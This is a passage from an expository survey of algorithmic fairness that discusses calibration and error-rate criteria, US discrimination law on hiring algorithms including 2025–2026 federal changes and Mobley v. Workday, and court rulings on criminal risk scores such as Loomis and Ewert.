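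Some philosophers would drop calibration as a requirement too. Lippert-Rasmussen, in *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias*, observes that people do not regard a lack of calibration in ordinary hiring as unfair bias, and doubts that algorithms should be judged differently. Hellman describes a professor whose exam measures women's knowledge more accurately than men's. Whether that is unfair to men depends on whether the errors raise or lower their grades. Hedden argues for calibration on the grounds that without it a judge would have to interpret the same score differently depending on a person's group, though he does not claim to have proved that calibration is necessary.

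### What calibration leaves out

Even if calibration is necessary, it permits deliberate discrimination. Corbett-Davies and Goel describe a bank that tries to refuse Black applicants by scoring everyone on zip code alone, much like the illegal practice of redlining. In an invented example, everyone in North has a 10 percent risk of default, while in South half the applicants have a 10 percent risk and half have a 70 percent risk. The bank could use income to tell them apart, but it ignores income and gives everyone in South a score of 0.40, which is calibrated because it matches their average risk. The bank lends only to applicants who score below 0.30, so it refuses everyone in South, including those with the same 10 percent risk as applicants in North.

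Suppose 800 of 1,000 Black applicants live in South, compared with 200 of 1,000 white applicants. Black and white applicants with the same score default equally often, so the scores are calibrated. But among applicants whose true risk is 10 percent, the bank turns away 400 of 600 Black applicants (67 percent) and 100 of 900 white applicants (11 percent).

A court could do something similar by ignoring information about one group only. In the Broward County data, 12 percent of white defendants were rearrested for a violent offense. A tool that gave every white defendant a score of 0.12 would be calibrated for them, and a judge who used a detention threshold of 0.25 would release them all. If the tool scored Black defendants individually, the judge would still detain some of them. A comparison of false positive rates would reveal the disparity, but base rate tracking would not, because the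 average scores would still match the base rates.

An incompetent developer could produce the same result by leaving out a useful input. Corbett-Davies and Goel argue that developers should use all the available information that improves the estimate, including protected traits where they help. One objection is that this requirement has no obvious limit, since a better tool is nearly always possible. Hellman doubts that anyone has a right to the best available tool, and points out that such a right would belong to everyone, so it would not be a claim about equality between groups. The objection is weaker in the bank's case, because the bank already knows applicants' incomes and refuses to use them, which harms mainly one group.

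More seriously, Zanger-Tishler and colleagues showed that extra information can make a model trained on arrests worse at predicting offenses. The advice to use all available information therefore depends on having a sound label.

Calibration can also conflict with blindness to group membership. Hedden imagines two rooms of unlabeled coins, where every coin has a 0.10 chance of landing heads in one room and a 0.30 chance in the other. An algorithm can give calibrated scores only by taking into account which room a coin is in. If fairness required both calibration and blindness, no algorithm could be fair here without better information, so Hedden would give up the blindness requirement.

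### Unequal conditions and punishment by prediction

Many critics think the debate over fairness criteria focuses too much on the tools and too little on unfair social conditions. If poverty, bad schools and heavy policing lead to different arrest rates between groups, a calibrated tool's scores will reflect the difference and an adjusted tool's scores will hide it, but neither tool will change those conditions. Zhang (2022), in *Affirmative Algorithms*, argues that most fairness criteria equalize some form of accuracy, and that equal accuracy is not enough for equal justice.

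Hedden concludes from this that a government could leave an accurate risk tool alone and instead reform the courts, pay reparations or change what officials do with the scores. Similarly, a city worried about how a rush-hour driving fee would affect poor commuters would do better to keep the fee simple and cut their taxes than to exempt them. Hedden admits that feasibility is a weakness of this approach. A county that buys a risk tool cannot rewrite national tax law, and the company that sells it cannot tell judges how to use it. If nobody else is going to act, changing the algorithm may be the best option left.

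Some forms of evidence may be more objectionable than others even if they lead to the same pattern of errors. *Evidence Without Injustice* (2025) compares two policing algorithms whose mistakes, such as unnecessary stops, fall disproportionately on minorities. It proposes a test called counterfactual independence. Under this test, officials should ask, roughly, whether the evidence would still support the same conclusion if the structural injustice behind it had not existed. A recording of a burglary would pass, but a forecast based on a neighborhood's arrest history might not if past discrimination accounts for much of that history. The test has the same problem as counterfactual fairness, because someone has to describe a society without the injustice.

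The legal scholar Aziz Huq would judge a criminal justice tool by its effects on a racial minority as a whole, including crime victims and others the tool never scores. On this view, a high false positive rate could be acceptable if preventing violence helps Black residents more than mistaken detentions hurt them. Hellman replies with the example of an exam that gives low grades to many capable men. Less skilled men who did not take the exam might benefit from reduced competition for jobs, but that would not make it fair to the men who took it. The reply is convincing about the people scored, but it does not show that their complaint should outweigh everything else, and Hellman agrees that benefits to others have moral weight.

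Another proposal is to change what a high score leads to. Hellman endorses a suggestion by the legal scholar Sandra Mayson that courts respond to risk with support and opportunities instead of jail. A false positive would then give someone help they did not need, and a racial gap in such errors would matter much less. Both scholars recognize this would be hard to achieve. It also would not remove every concern, since a check-in with county staff is a burden if missing it leads to an arrest.

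One objection to punishing people based on predictions would remain even if the tools treated all groups equally. *Beyond Algorithmic Equality*, a law journal article on predictive punishment, notes that financial stress, parental neglect, domestic violence and the criminality of friends or family can raise a person's risk score. Most of these things are beyond people's control, so the tools may treat people as if they were destined to offend. The article suggests that people often describe their discomfort with this as a worry about inequality.

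Suppose two people commit the same burglary, and a judge adds a year to one person's sentence because of a high risk score. If punishment should match what a person did, the extra year is wrong whether or not the tool's error rates are equal across groups. A tool that wrongly flagged 20 percent of non-reoffenders in every racial group would have equal false positive rates, one of the two conditions of equalized odds, but one in five non-reoffenders would still serve extra time because of a predicted crime they would not commit.

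Defenders of risk tools can answer that judges made such predictions long before software did, and that removing the score would leave the practice in place but make it less consistent. This is a reason to prefer scores to unaided judgment, but it does not justify the practice itself. The objection applies most directly when scores are used to lengthen sentences, and much less when a county uses them to decide who gets court reminders. Bail falls between the two, because the law does not treat detention before trial as punishment, although a detained person can lose a job and months of freedom.

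### When selection is a benefit

These arguments lead to different conclusions about hiring, where a high score helps the person who gets it. Hellman's figures for an imaginary exam work equally well for a hiring screen if an A means a recommendation.

| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Prepared, got an A | 60 | 16 |
| Prepared, got a C | 6 | 22 |
| Unprepared, got an A | 20 | 5 |
| Unprepared, got a C | 14 | 57 |
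| Prepared, among those with an A | 75% | 76% |

An employer has no reason to trust a woman's A less than a man's. But 91 percent of prepared women get an A, compared with 42 percent of prepared men. On the equal-risk argument, capable men have a complaint because they run a much greater risk of being denied a job they could do. Hellman would want to know why the groups differ before calling the exam unfair, and thinks the gap is more worrying when it harms a historically mistreated group.

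Under the single-threshold view, the employer should set one bar for predicted performance and ignore the gap. This argument is weaker for hiring than for bail. In a 2023 revision of their paper, written with three colleagues, Corbett-Davies and Goel contrast diabetes screening with college admissions. A clinic can test everyone who would benefit, so one person's test takes nothing from anyone else, and people broadly agree on what a good policy would do. A college has limited places and stakeholders with different priorities. An employer with 20 interview slots is more like the college. It can rank applicants by predicted performance, but it must still decide how much performance should count against other aims, such as opening a profession to people it used to exclude.

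A hiring screen that scored applicants only by the college they attended could be calibrated by race and still turn away capable people from less prestigious colleges. If Black applicants were more likely to have attended those colleges, the loss would fall mainly on them. A work sample might identify the capable applicants, but an auditor who checked only calibration would have no reason to ask for one.

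The objection to punishment by prediction mostly does not apply in hiring, because an employer who picks the most promising applicant is not punishing the others. The objection about compounding injustice still applies. An applicant who attended an underfunded school may really be less prepared, and rejection adds to that disadvantage. The harm grows if other employers use the same screen. Mayson's remedy is harder to adapt, since an employer could offer training to some rejected applicants but could not give them all the job. Hellman acknowledges that employment decisions would need different strategies.

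Kasy (2024), in *Algorithmic bias and racial inequality*, objects that most definitions of bias are based on the employer's goals, because they count a decision as biased only if it departs from maximizing profit. An employer who rejects applicants from underfunded schools because they would be less productive is unbiased in this sense, even if the policy widens racial inequality. Kasy would instead measure how automated decisions change the distribution of welfare between and within groups. For a hiring screen, that would mean tracking whether rejected applicants found other work and what it paid.

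## Discrimination law and hiring algorithms

An American employer that puts a fairness constraint on a hiring screen has to avoid liability for both disparate treatment and disparate impact, and a step that lowers one risk can raise the other. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 prohibits both forms of discrimination on the basis of race, color, religion, sex or national origin. Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of one of these traits, while disparate impact means using a neutral practice that disproportionately harms one group without adequate justification.

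### Treatment and impact

Some uses of hiring software are plainly disparate treatment. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the agency that enforces Title VII, sued the tutoring company iTutorGroup because its software automatically rejected women aged 55 or older and men aged 60 or older. The company settled in 2023 for $365,000.

Disparate impact doesn't require such a rule. In *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), the company required a high school diploma or a passing score on a general intelligence test. Both requirements excluded Black workers disproportionately, and neither was significantly related to doing the job well. The lower courts had found no intent to discriminate, but the Supreme Court held that the requirements were unlawful even without such intent. Congress wrote disparate impact into the statute in 1991. A claim now has three steps, which the law firm Constangy's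 *DOJ says EEOC’s disparate impact standards are unconstitutional* also sets out.

1. The applicant shows that a particular employment practice causes a disparate impact.
2. The employer shows that the practice is related to the job and consistent with business necessity.
3. If the employer succeeds, the applicant can still win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt an alternative that would reduce the impact.

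An applicant must identify the hiring practice that caused an imbalance in the workforce. The Supreme Court required this in *Wards Cove v. Atonio* (1989), even though workers at an Alaskan salmon cannery had shown that most of the skilled jobs went to white people and most of the cannery jobs to nonwhite people. A hiring screen is easier to identify than a manager's habits because it is one step with recorded results. The Civil Rights Act of 1991 also lets an applicant challenge a process as a whole if its parts can't be separated, which may help applicants challenge a model whose inputs interact.

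An employer cannot excuse a biased screening step by balancing the final selection numbers. In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), 54 percent of Black candidates and 80 percent of white candidates passed a written test for promotion. The state then promoted 23 percent of the Black candidates and 14 percent of the white ones. The Supreme Court still let the Black candidates who had failed the test sue, because Title VII protects individuals and the test had kept them from being considered for promotion.

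### The four-fifths rule and the significance test

To measure impact, analysts usually start with the impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by the rate of the group selected most often. If a screen recommends 35 percent of Black applicants and 50 percent of white applicants, the ratio is 0.35/0.50 = 0.70. A ratio below 0.80 generally counts as evidence of impact under the four-fifths rule in the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which the EEOC and three other federal bodies adopted in 1978.

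The ratio takes no account of how many people applied, so courts also ask whether chance could explain the gap. A common test divides the difference between the two selection rates by its standard error:

z = (p₁ − p₂) / √[p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)],

where p₁ and p₂ are the two groups' selection rates, n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of applicants, and p is the selection rate for everyone together. Courts often look for a z of about 2 or more, which chance alone would produce about one time in twenty.

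| Applicants in each group | Selection rates | Impact ratio | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 35% and 50% | 0.70 | 0.96 |
| 100 | 35% and 50% | 0.70 | 2.15 |
| 10,000 | 48% and 50% | 0.96 | 2.83 |

The small employer's failure under the four-fifths rule could easily be due to chance, while the large employer passes despite a gap that is almost certainly real. Online screens often process thousands of applicants, so even slight differences in selection rates become statistically significant, and a court then has to decide whether they are large enough to matter.

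The ratio can also make a gap look small when a screen passes nearly everyone. If 98 percent of men and 90 percent of women pass, the ratio is 0.92, but the screen rejects women five times as often as men.

This first step compares selection rates, but Title VII does not require them to be equal. Under the statute, employers need not give any group preferential treatment to correct an imbalance. A screen with a large impact is lawful if the employer can justify it and the applicant can't show a better alternative.

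### What an employer has to justify

The Uniform Guidelines describe three ways to show that a selection procedure is valid. An employer can show that scores predict or correlate with important parts of job performance, that the test is a representative sample of the work (such as a typing test for a typist), or that it measures a trait known to matter in the job. Many hiring algorithms would need the first kind of evidence, and those trained only to find people who resemble current employees may have none.

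Validation is expensive, and how much the statute requires is now disputed. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), a Justice Department opinion written for the EEOC, counts 34 essential items of documentation for the first kind of evidence, 19 for the second and 25 for the third. It concludes that the Guidelines require too much. Under its reading of Title VII, background checks, aptitude tests and SAT scores are presumptively job-related, and an employer has to show only that a practice is a reasonable way to serve a valid business purpose.

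None of those examples is a machine-learning model, but the standard would protect most of them. An employer could probably defend a phone game that weakly predicts how long people stay in a job. But the presumption is hard to reconcile with the statute, because it restores much of the advantage that Congress took from employers in 1991. *Wards Cove* had left the burden of persuasion with the workers, and Congress reversed that part of the decision by requiring the employer to "demonstrate" that a practice is job-related.

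At the third step, an applicant could point to a less discriminatory model that is about as accurate but has a smaller gap. Suppose an employer's screen is 75.0 percent accurate with an impact ratio of 0.70, and another model is 74.6 percent accurate with a ratio of 0.90. The Office of Legal Counsel would let the employer keep the first model. It thinks an alternative must serve the employer's goals "just as well", including on cost, and that reasonable doubt about how well it serves those goals or what it costs should favor the employer.

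The phrase "equally effective" comes from *Wards Cove* and from an opinion a year earlier that only four justices joined, not from the statute's provision on alternatives. Under the 1991 act, courts should apply the concept of an alternative practice as the law stood on June 4, 1989, the day before the Supreme Court decided *Wards Cove*. A court could therefore accept an alternative that costs slightly more or predicts slightly less well. If it did not, the many near-equal models that researchers have found would be of little use to applicants. They would have to find a model with no measurable disadvantage, and they would need the employer's data to look for it.

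### Correcting a gap can be discrimination too

The simplest way to raise an impact ratio is to use a lower threshold for the group with the lower selection rate. Congress banned this in the same 1991 act, which forbids adjusting the scores of employment-related tests, using different cutoffs, or otherwise altering the results on the basis of race, color, religion, sex or national origin. Before the act, state employment offices had been giving applicants a federal aptitude test and reporting each person's percentile among test takers of the same race, so employers could see the same percentile for two people with different raw scores.

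*Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009) limited another kind of correction, discarding test results. New Haven, Connecticut, gave its firefighters promotion exams. On the lieutenant exam, 25 of 43 white candidates and 6 of 19 Black candidates passed, an impact ratio of 0.54. The city feared a disparate impact suit and threw out the results. White and Hispanic firefighters who had done well sued and won. The Supreme Court held that an employer that discards results because of race commits disparate treatment unless it has a "strong basis in evidence" that keeping them would make it liable for disparate impact. New Haven had shown a large gap, but not that the exams were unrelated to the job or that the city had refused an equally valid alternative.

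An employer in New Haven's position could have broken the law either by keeping the exam or by dropping it. The Office of Legal Counsel treats this as the central defect of disparate impact. It argues that because nearly every hiring practice affects some group more than another, employers always have a reason to look at the racial results and adjust. But *Ricci* also gives employers a way to avoid this conflict, because the majority wrote that Title VII does not stop them from considering, before they give a test, how to design it so that people of every race have a fair opportunity.

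The legal risk of a fairness constraint therefore depends partly on how the developer imposes it.

| Method | Uses group to score each applicant? | Main legal problem |
|---|---|---|
| Separate thresholds or randomized decisions by group | Yes | The 1991 ban on different cutoffs and altered results |
| Subtracting group averages from inputs | Yes | Probably the same ban |
| Reweighing or constrained training | No | Whether using race in training is disparate treatment |
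| Choosing the model with the smallest gap | No | Whether choosing a model for its racial results is disparate treatment |

Even the first two rows are not quite settled. The ban covers "employment related tests", and a court might decide that software for ranking résumés is not such a test, though few employers would want to rely on such a ruling.

### Using race only in training

Suppose a hiring screen gives 10 points for an unbroken work history. The developer retrains it with a limit on the gap between men and women, and an unbroken history is then worth only 4 points, because women more often have career breaks. A man with an unbroken history drops from 72 points to 66 and misses the cutoff of 70. A woman with the same history also gets 66. The retrained model scores both applicants the same way, but the developer changed it because of sex.

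Whether the man has a claim depends on whether the treatment at issue is the decision about him or the choice of model. The decision about him gives him no claim, since a woman with his record would have lost the same 6 points. The choice of model might, because sex was part of the reason for it.

The law professor Pauline Kim, in *Race-Aware Algorithms* (2022), argues that much of this work is not disparate treatment. Developers make many choices about data, labels and inputs, she reasons, so there is no single correct model from which a fairer one departs, and the man in the example was never entitled to his 10 points. Hellman also argues that race can lawfully inform which other facts an algorithm uses. Daniel Ho and Alice Xiang, in *Affirmative Algorithms: The Legal Grounds for Fairness as Awareness* (2020), are less confident. They warn that judges who object to any racial classification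 could see race-aware training as affirmative action by software, and they look for a stronger legal basis in court decisions on government contracting.

Zachary Lipton, Alexandra Chouldechova and Julian McAuley showed in 2018 that a model trained to reduce a gap between the sexes may do so through proxies if it can't use sex when scoring people. In their invented hiring data, the constrained model gave higher scores for long hair, which had nothing to do with the job. This helped long-haired men and hurt short-haired women, some of whom the unconstrained model would have hired. They concluded that separate thresholds for men and women were more accurate and made the constraint's effects clearer. The 1991 act bans such thresholds for employment tests, so it may push developers toward the method that works worse.

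The closest precedent supports race-conscious design. After a lawsuit over earlier exams, Nassau County, New York, gave police applicants a test with 25 parts. Its designers then chose to count only nine, partly because that combination had less adverse impact on minority applicants while still predicting performance. In *Hayden v. County of Nassau* (1999), a federal appeals court found no disparate treatment because the county scored everyone on the same nine parts. Choosing the parts this way closely resembles searching a set of models that perform almost equally well for the one with the smallest gap between groups. But the decision binds only courts in three states, and it came ten years before *Ricci*.

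In 2023 the Supreme Court struck down race-conscious admissions at Harvard and the University of North Carolina. The ruling concerned the Constitution and Title VI, which covers recipients of federal money, so it did not change Title VII directly. But Justice Gorsuch pointed out in a concurring opinion that Title VI and Title VII use nearly the same language. The ruling weakens any defense of giving individual applicants credit for their race, but it has much less bearing on a model that does not use race when scoring people.

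The Office of Legal Counsel goes further and argues that even a race-neutral step is intentional discrimination if its purpose is to alter the racial balance. That would cover constrained training and probably a search for less discriminatory models too. It cites Justice Alito's 2024 dissent from the Supreme Court's refusal to hear a challenge to a Virginia high school's race-neutral admissions policy. Neither the dissent nor the refusal is binding precedent on the question. The argument is also hard to reconcile with the opinion's own third step, which makes employers liable for refusing an equally good alternative with less disparate impact. An employer can't know that it has such an alternative without comparing the racial results.

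Under current law, an employer has a good defense if it compares race-blind models before using any of them and picks one that is as accurate as the others but has a smaller gap. An employer is at greater legal risk if it uses constrained training that gives up noticeable accuracy to reach a numerical target. No appeals court has decided where the line between these cases falls.

### The federal retreat in 2025 and 2026

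In April 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to give disparate impact low priority, according to JURIST's *DOJ legal opinion challenges EEOC ‘disparate impact’ policies* (2026). The Justice Department and the EEOC then stopped using the theory in civil rights enforcement, as reported in Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026).

The June 2026 opinion supplied the legal argument, which would keep disparate impact only as a way to detect practices that probably reflect intentional discrimination. When it came out, the Justice Department told businesses that they could use tests related to job performance without fear of violating Title VII merely because groups got different results. That advice is too strong, because private plaintiffs can still sue and judges can disagree with the department. The law firm Crowell & Moring's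 *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026) notes that the opinion lacks the force of law.

Other agencies followed. On July 31, the Office of Personnel Management removed references to the Uniform Guidelines from the federal government's own hiring rules. Federal agencies must still use job-related selection procedures, according to NT Lakis' *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References from Federal Hiring Regulations*. In August, the Federal Trade Commission, which mainly protects consumers, also cut back on disparate impact (Appel, 2026, *FTC pares back disparate impact*).

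On December 8, 2026, the EEOC voted 2–1 to rescind the selection standards in the Uniform Guidelines, including the four-fifths rule, according to TrustList's *EEOC votes to rescind the Uniform Guidelines and the four-fifths rule*. *EEOC Rescinds Longstanding Employee Selection Guidelines* (2026), from SHRM, the main American association of personnel managers, describes the measure as a final rule. The change does not repeal disparate impact, which is in the statute, and it doesn't bind the other agencies that adopted the Guidelines. The EEOC's summary of the plan, quoted in the National Law Review, said the rescission would not affect those agencies' interpretations.

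Also on December 8, the commission voted 2–1 to stop requiring large companies to report their workers' race, ethnicity and sex each year. NPR's *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule requiring companies to report workers' race* (2026) explains that investigators had often looked at these reports first when opening an inquiry. Andrea Lucas, the EEOC's chair, said companies had misused such data to favor some groups, and that a decision is unlawful if race or sex motivates it "in whole or in part." Kalpana Kotagal, the commission's only Democrat, replied that erasing the data would make discrimination harder to prove.

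The commission has separately withdrawn its guidelines on affirmative action, which had protected employers that followed them. The withdrawal did not make voluntary plans illegal, but Arnall Golden Gregory's *What Employers Need to Know About the EEOC's Rescission* warns that employers can no longer rely on that protection.

Employers that stop measuring disparate impact may lose a private suit over a gap they could have found and fixed, but if they measure it and change a screen to reduce it, the EEOC's current leadership may treat the change as discrimination. The four-fifths rule will probably remain in use, since courts have used it for decades and several state and city rules rely on the same ratio.

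### Mobley v. Workday

The most important test of disparate impact against hiring software is a private suit that Derek Mobley filed in federal court in California in 2023. He sued the software company Workday rather than the employers that used its software. Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, said he had applied for more than 100 jobs at these companies and was turned down every time. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied.

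Title VII and the federal age and disability discrimination laws apply to employers, employment agencies and their agents, and Workday argued that a software vendor was none of these. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin rejected the claim that Workday was an employment agency but allowed the claim that it was an agent, because employers had allegedly delegated to it the traditional job of rejecting candidates. She contrasted this with an employer using a spreadsheet to sort applicants. She dismissed the intentional discrimination claim and let the disparate impact claims continue.

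In May 2025, Lin allowed the age claim to proceed as a nationwide collective action, open to people aged 40 or over who had applied through Workday since September 2020 and been denied a recommendation. Workday objected that the group could be enormous, since its software had processed 1.1 billion rejections in that period. Lin replied that even if discrimination was widespread, that was no reason to withhold notice from the people affected. Two months later she extended the collective to applicants screened by HiredScore, a product Workday had bought in 2024. None of these rulings decided whether the software discriminates. To win, the applicants still have to show that Workday's tools caused the impact, even though each employer chooses its own settings and requirements.

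The federal retreat matters less here than it would in a case about race alone. The Office of Legal Counsel expressly left age claims out of its opinion because the Constitution treats age differently from race. But age law is easier on employers, because a defendant can win by showing that it relied on a reasonable factor other than age, even if it did not look for a less discriminatory alternative.

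If Lin's view of agency prevails, it would give vendors a reason to test their screening tools. An employer with 200 applicants may not have enough data to detect a gap between groups, but a vendor whose tool serves thousands of employers does.

### City and state rules

New York City was the first American jurisdiction to require audits of hiring algorithms. The city began enforcing Local Law 144 in July 2023. The law bars employers from using an automated tool for hiring or promotion unless an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. Employers must publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool at least ten business days before using it. Auditors calculate impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by the two combined.

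The law sets no minimum ratio. An employer can publish a ratio of 0.50 and keep using the tool, though anyone who wanted to sue could use that figure as evidence.

When a tool scores applicants, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median, which can miss a gap in who gets interviewed. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 52 men and 48 women score above the median. The ratio of the women's rate to the men's is 0.92. If the employer interviews only the top 20, and 15 of them are men, the ratio for interviews is 0.33.

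Employers also have considerable discretion to decide that the law doesn't cover them. The city's rules apply only when a tool's output is the sole factor, outweighs every other factor or overrides a human conclusion. A company whose recruiters also consider other factors can conclude that it is exempt. When researchers checked the websites of 391 employers in early 2024, they found audit reports for 18 and notices to candidates for 13. They could not tell how many of the others were breaking the law, because an employer that thinks it is exempt would have no reason to post either document.

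The New York State Comptroller audited the city's enforcement in December 2025. The city's consumer and worker protection department had mostly waited for complaints, and it received two in two years. Complaints are a poor way to find violations because applicants seldom know that software has rejected them. When the auditors called the city's 311 helpline about hiring software, three-quarters of their calls did not reach the right place. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of noncompliance, but the auditors found at least 17 possible cases among the same companies.

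States have mostly extended ordinary discrimination law to software instead of requiring audits. California's rules, in force since October 2025, confirm that its employment discrimination law covers automated systems and require employers to keep data from those systems for four years. A court can consider whether an employer tested for bias, how well it tested and how it responded to the results. An Illinois law in force since January 2026 forbids employers to use AI that discriminates in hiring, even unintentionally, and requires them to tell people when they use AI in hiring decisions. It also bars using zip codes as a proxy for a protected group. An employer can comply with that rule by removing zip codes from the system's inputs, even if an applicant's high school or commuting time reveals much the same information.

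## The law on risk scores in criminal justice

Title VII covers employers, so a criminal defendant can't use it to challenge a risk score. The limits on courts and prisons come mainly from the Constitution, which guarantees equal protection of the laws and forbids the government to take away a person's liberty without due process. Neither provision gives defendants a general claim of disparate impact.

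### Why unequal error rates rarely win

The Supreme Court separated the two bodies of law in *Washington v. Davis* (1976). Black applicants to the police force in Washington, D.C., had failed a written test about four times as often as white applicants. Under *Griggs*, an employer would have had to justify such a test. But these applicants relied on the Constitution, and the Court held that they had to prove a discriminatory purpose. A disproportionate effect could help prove that purpose but was not enough alone.

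Discriminatory purpose is hard to prove with statistics. In *McCleskey v. Kemp* (1987), McCleskey, a Black man on death row in Georgia, cited a study of the state's murder cases in which defendants charged with killing white victims were 4.3 times as likely to be sentenced to death as those charged with killing Black victims. The Court assumed that the study was sound but upheld the sentence, because McCleskey had not shown that anyone in his own case acted with discriminatory purpose.

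If a risk tool doesn't use race, a defendant challenging it must prove both unequal effects and discriminatory intent, according to *Algorithms and Recidivism* (Scaria, Subramanian and colleagues, 2024), a review of 126 papers on risk tools. The racial gap that ProPublica found in COMPAS's false positive rates is evidence only of unequal effects. Officials who know about such a gap can lawfully keep using the tool, because the Supreme Court held in *Personnel Administrator v. Feeney* (1979) that the government must have acted at least partly "because of" the harm to a group, not merely "in spite of" it.

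Title VI of the Civil Rights Act covers courts and prisons that take federal money, but since *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001) private plaintiffs can sue under it only for intentional discrimination.

### Using sex or race in a tool

When the government openly classifies people by a trait, a challenger doesn't need to prove discriminatory purpose separately, and judges examine the government's reasons. *How May U.S. Courts Scrutinize Their Recidivism Risk Assessment Tools?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2025) relates fairness criteria to the three levels of review.

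| Level of review | Traits | Government's interest must be | Policy must be |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict scrutiny | Race, national origin | Compelling | The least restrictive means |
| Intermediate scrutiny | Sex | Important | Substantially related to the interest |
| Rational basis | Age, disability | Legitimate | Rationally connected to the interest |

A tool that uses sex to calculate scores, such as PATTERN with its separate scales for men and women, faces intermediate scrutiny. Public safety is clearly an important interest, so the dispute would be about how closely the use of sex serves it. The government could cite Broward County, where women reoffended less often than men with the same COMPAS score. A man could answer with *Craig v. Boren* (1976), in which the Supreme Court struck down an Oklahoma law that let women buy weak beer at 18 but made men wait until 21. Police had arrested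 2 percent of men aged 18 to 20 for drunk driving, compared with 0.18 percent of women. Although the men's rate was eleven times as high, the law restricted all young men because of a small minority. A risk tool is probably easier to defend, because sex is only one of many facts it uses, but the Supreme Court has not decided the question.

Courts would almost certainly strike down separate thresholds by race. Under the thresholds that Corbett-Davies and Goel calculated for Broward County, a court would detain a white defendant with a 20 percent risk but release a Black defendant with the same risk. Strict scrutiny would apply even if the county aimed to help a disadvantaged group, because *Adarand v. Peña* (1995) extended it to all racial classifications by federal, state and local government. The county would need a compelling reason, such as correcting its own proven discrimination. It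 would also have to explain why a race-neutral change, such as a higher threshold for everyone, would not work.

The law is least clear about a tool whose developer limits a racial gap during training but does not use race to score anyone. As with a constrained hiring screen, people with the same record get the same score regardless of race, so a white defendant whom the limit moved from medium to high risk would have to prove a racial purpose. Under *Feeney*, the agency could answer that it meant to reduce mistakes about Black defendants, not to harm white defendants. Judges who treat any racial aim as suspect might reject that answer.

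Nguyen and colleagues read the Equal Protection Clause as support for both group and individual fairness. For group fairness, they cite the statement in *Davis* that disproportionate impact is "not irrelevant". This is weak support, because the Court meant that unequal effects can be evidence of discriminatory purpose, not that the government must remove them. For individual fairness, they cite decisions since 1920 that require the government to treat "similarly situated" people alike. This requirement resembles the distance rule of Dwork and colleagues and has the same difficulty, because someone has to decide which defendants are similar.

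Their survey of state law shows that legislators can require more than the Constitution does. California requires information on a pretrial tool's accuracy by race and sex, and Illinois prohibits its statewide tool from discriminating by race, gender, education, income or neighborhood. They found no statute that requires individual fairness. States also differ on which inputs they allow. Pennsylvania's sentencing rules count age and sex as risk factors, while New Jersey bars pretrial recommendations that discriminate by gender.

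### State v. Loomis

The best-known American challenge to a risk score, the Wisconsin Supreme Court case *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), relied on due process instead of equal protection. Prosecutors believed that Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, trying to flee a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. COMPAS rated him high risk on all three of its scales. The sentencing report containing the scores warned that they were not meant to determine whether someone goes to prison or for how long. The judge ruled out probation, citing the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's record on supervision and the risk scores, and sentenced him to a total of six years in prison and five years of supervision.

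Loomis argued that judges should never consider COMPAS scores at sentencing. The court rejected each of his arguments.

| Loomis's argument | The court's answer |
|---|---|
| He could not check the score's accuracy because the company kept its method secret. | He could check the 21 listed questions and answers about his record, such as his 12 past arrests, and argue that the score was wrong. |
| The score described a group of people, not him. | A judge who weighs the score with other evidence still gives an individual sentence. |
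| The score took his sex into account. | Using sex makes scores more accurate, and he had not shown that the judge relied on it. |

The court's answer about secrecy is incomplete, because a defendant who sees the inputs can correct a wrong arrest count but can't tell how much it changed the score or whether the tool gives arrests too much weight. Secrecy also made it unclear how COMPAS used sex. Loomis said it treated sex as a risk factor, while the state said it only compared each person with others of the same sex. The court approved the use of sex without finding out which was true. It did not apply intermediate scrutiny, because Loomis had not made an equal protection claim.

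The court did set limits. Judges may not use the scores to decide whether to imprison someone or how severe a sentence should be. A score also cannot be the deciding factor in whether a person can safely stay in the community, and the judge must give independent reasons for the sentence. Any sentencing report with COMPAS scores must list these limits and include five warnings:

- The company has refused to disclose how it weights the factors or calculates the scores.
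- The scores can identify high-risk groups, but not a particular high-risk individual.
- Some studies have raised questions about whether COMPAS disproportionately rates minority offenders as high risk.
- COMPAS compares defendants with a national sample, and nobody has completed a validation study for Wisconsin.
- Its developers intended it for decisions about treatment, supervision and parole, not for sentencing.

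These limits are hard to apply. If a judge decides that someone can't safely stay in the community, prison usually follows, so a score can influence a decision that it is not supposed to determine. That arguably happened to Loomis, but the court upheld the sentence because the judge later said it would have been the same without COMPAS. The warnings are also vague, because they call for caution with a minority defendant's score but don't specify whether to adjust it or by how much.

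The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2017, and later defendants have faced the same problem of proof. In *People v. Younglove* (2019), a Michigan appeals court rejected a challenge to COMPAS because the defendants had no evidence that their judges gave the scores any weight. Nguyen and colleagues point out that most judges don't have to disclose how much weight they gave a score.

Challengers have done better when they asked for information. In *State v. Walls* (2017), a Kansas appeals court held that a defendant was entitled to see the full risk assessment behind his probation conditions. In *Flores v. Stanford* (2021), a federal judge in New York let an expert for prisoners convicted as juveniles examine COMPAS data under strict confidentiality rules. The prisoners wanted to show that the tool penalized them for their youth. The judge decided only that they could look for evidence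 of this, though Nguyen and colleagues interpret the ruling as an implicit stance against using age.

### Ewert v. Canada

In *Ewert v. Canada* (2018), a prisoner won at the Supreme Court of Canada without proving that a tool was biased. Jeffrey Ewert, an Indigenous (Métis) man who had spent more than 30 years in federal prisons, challenged five tools that the prison service used to assess psychopathy and the risk of reoffending. Their developers had built and tested them mainly on non-Indigenous people. Matychuk notes in *Eighteen Years of Inmate Litigation Culminates with Some Success* that the results can affect a prisoner's security level, parole hearings and eligibility for escorted leave.

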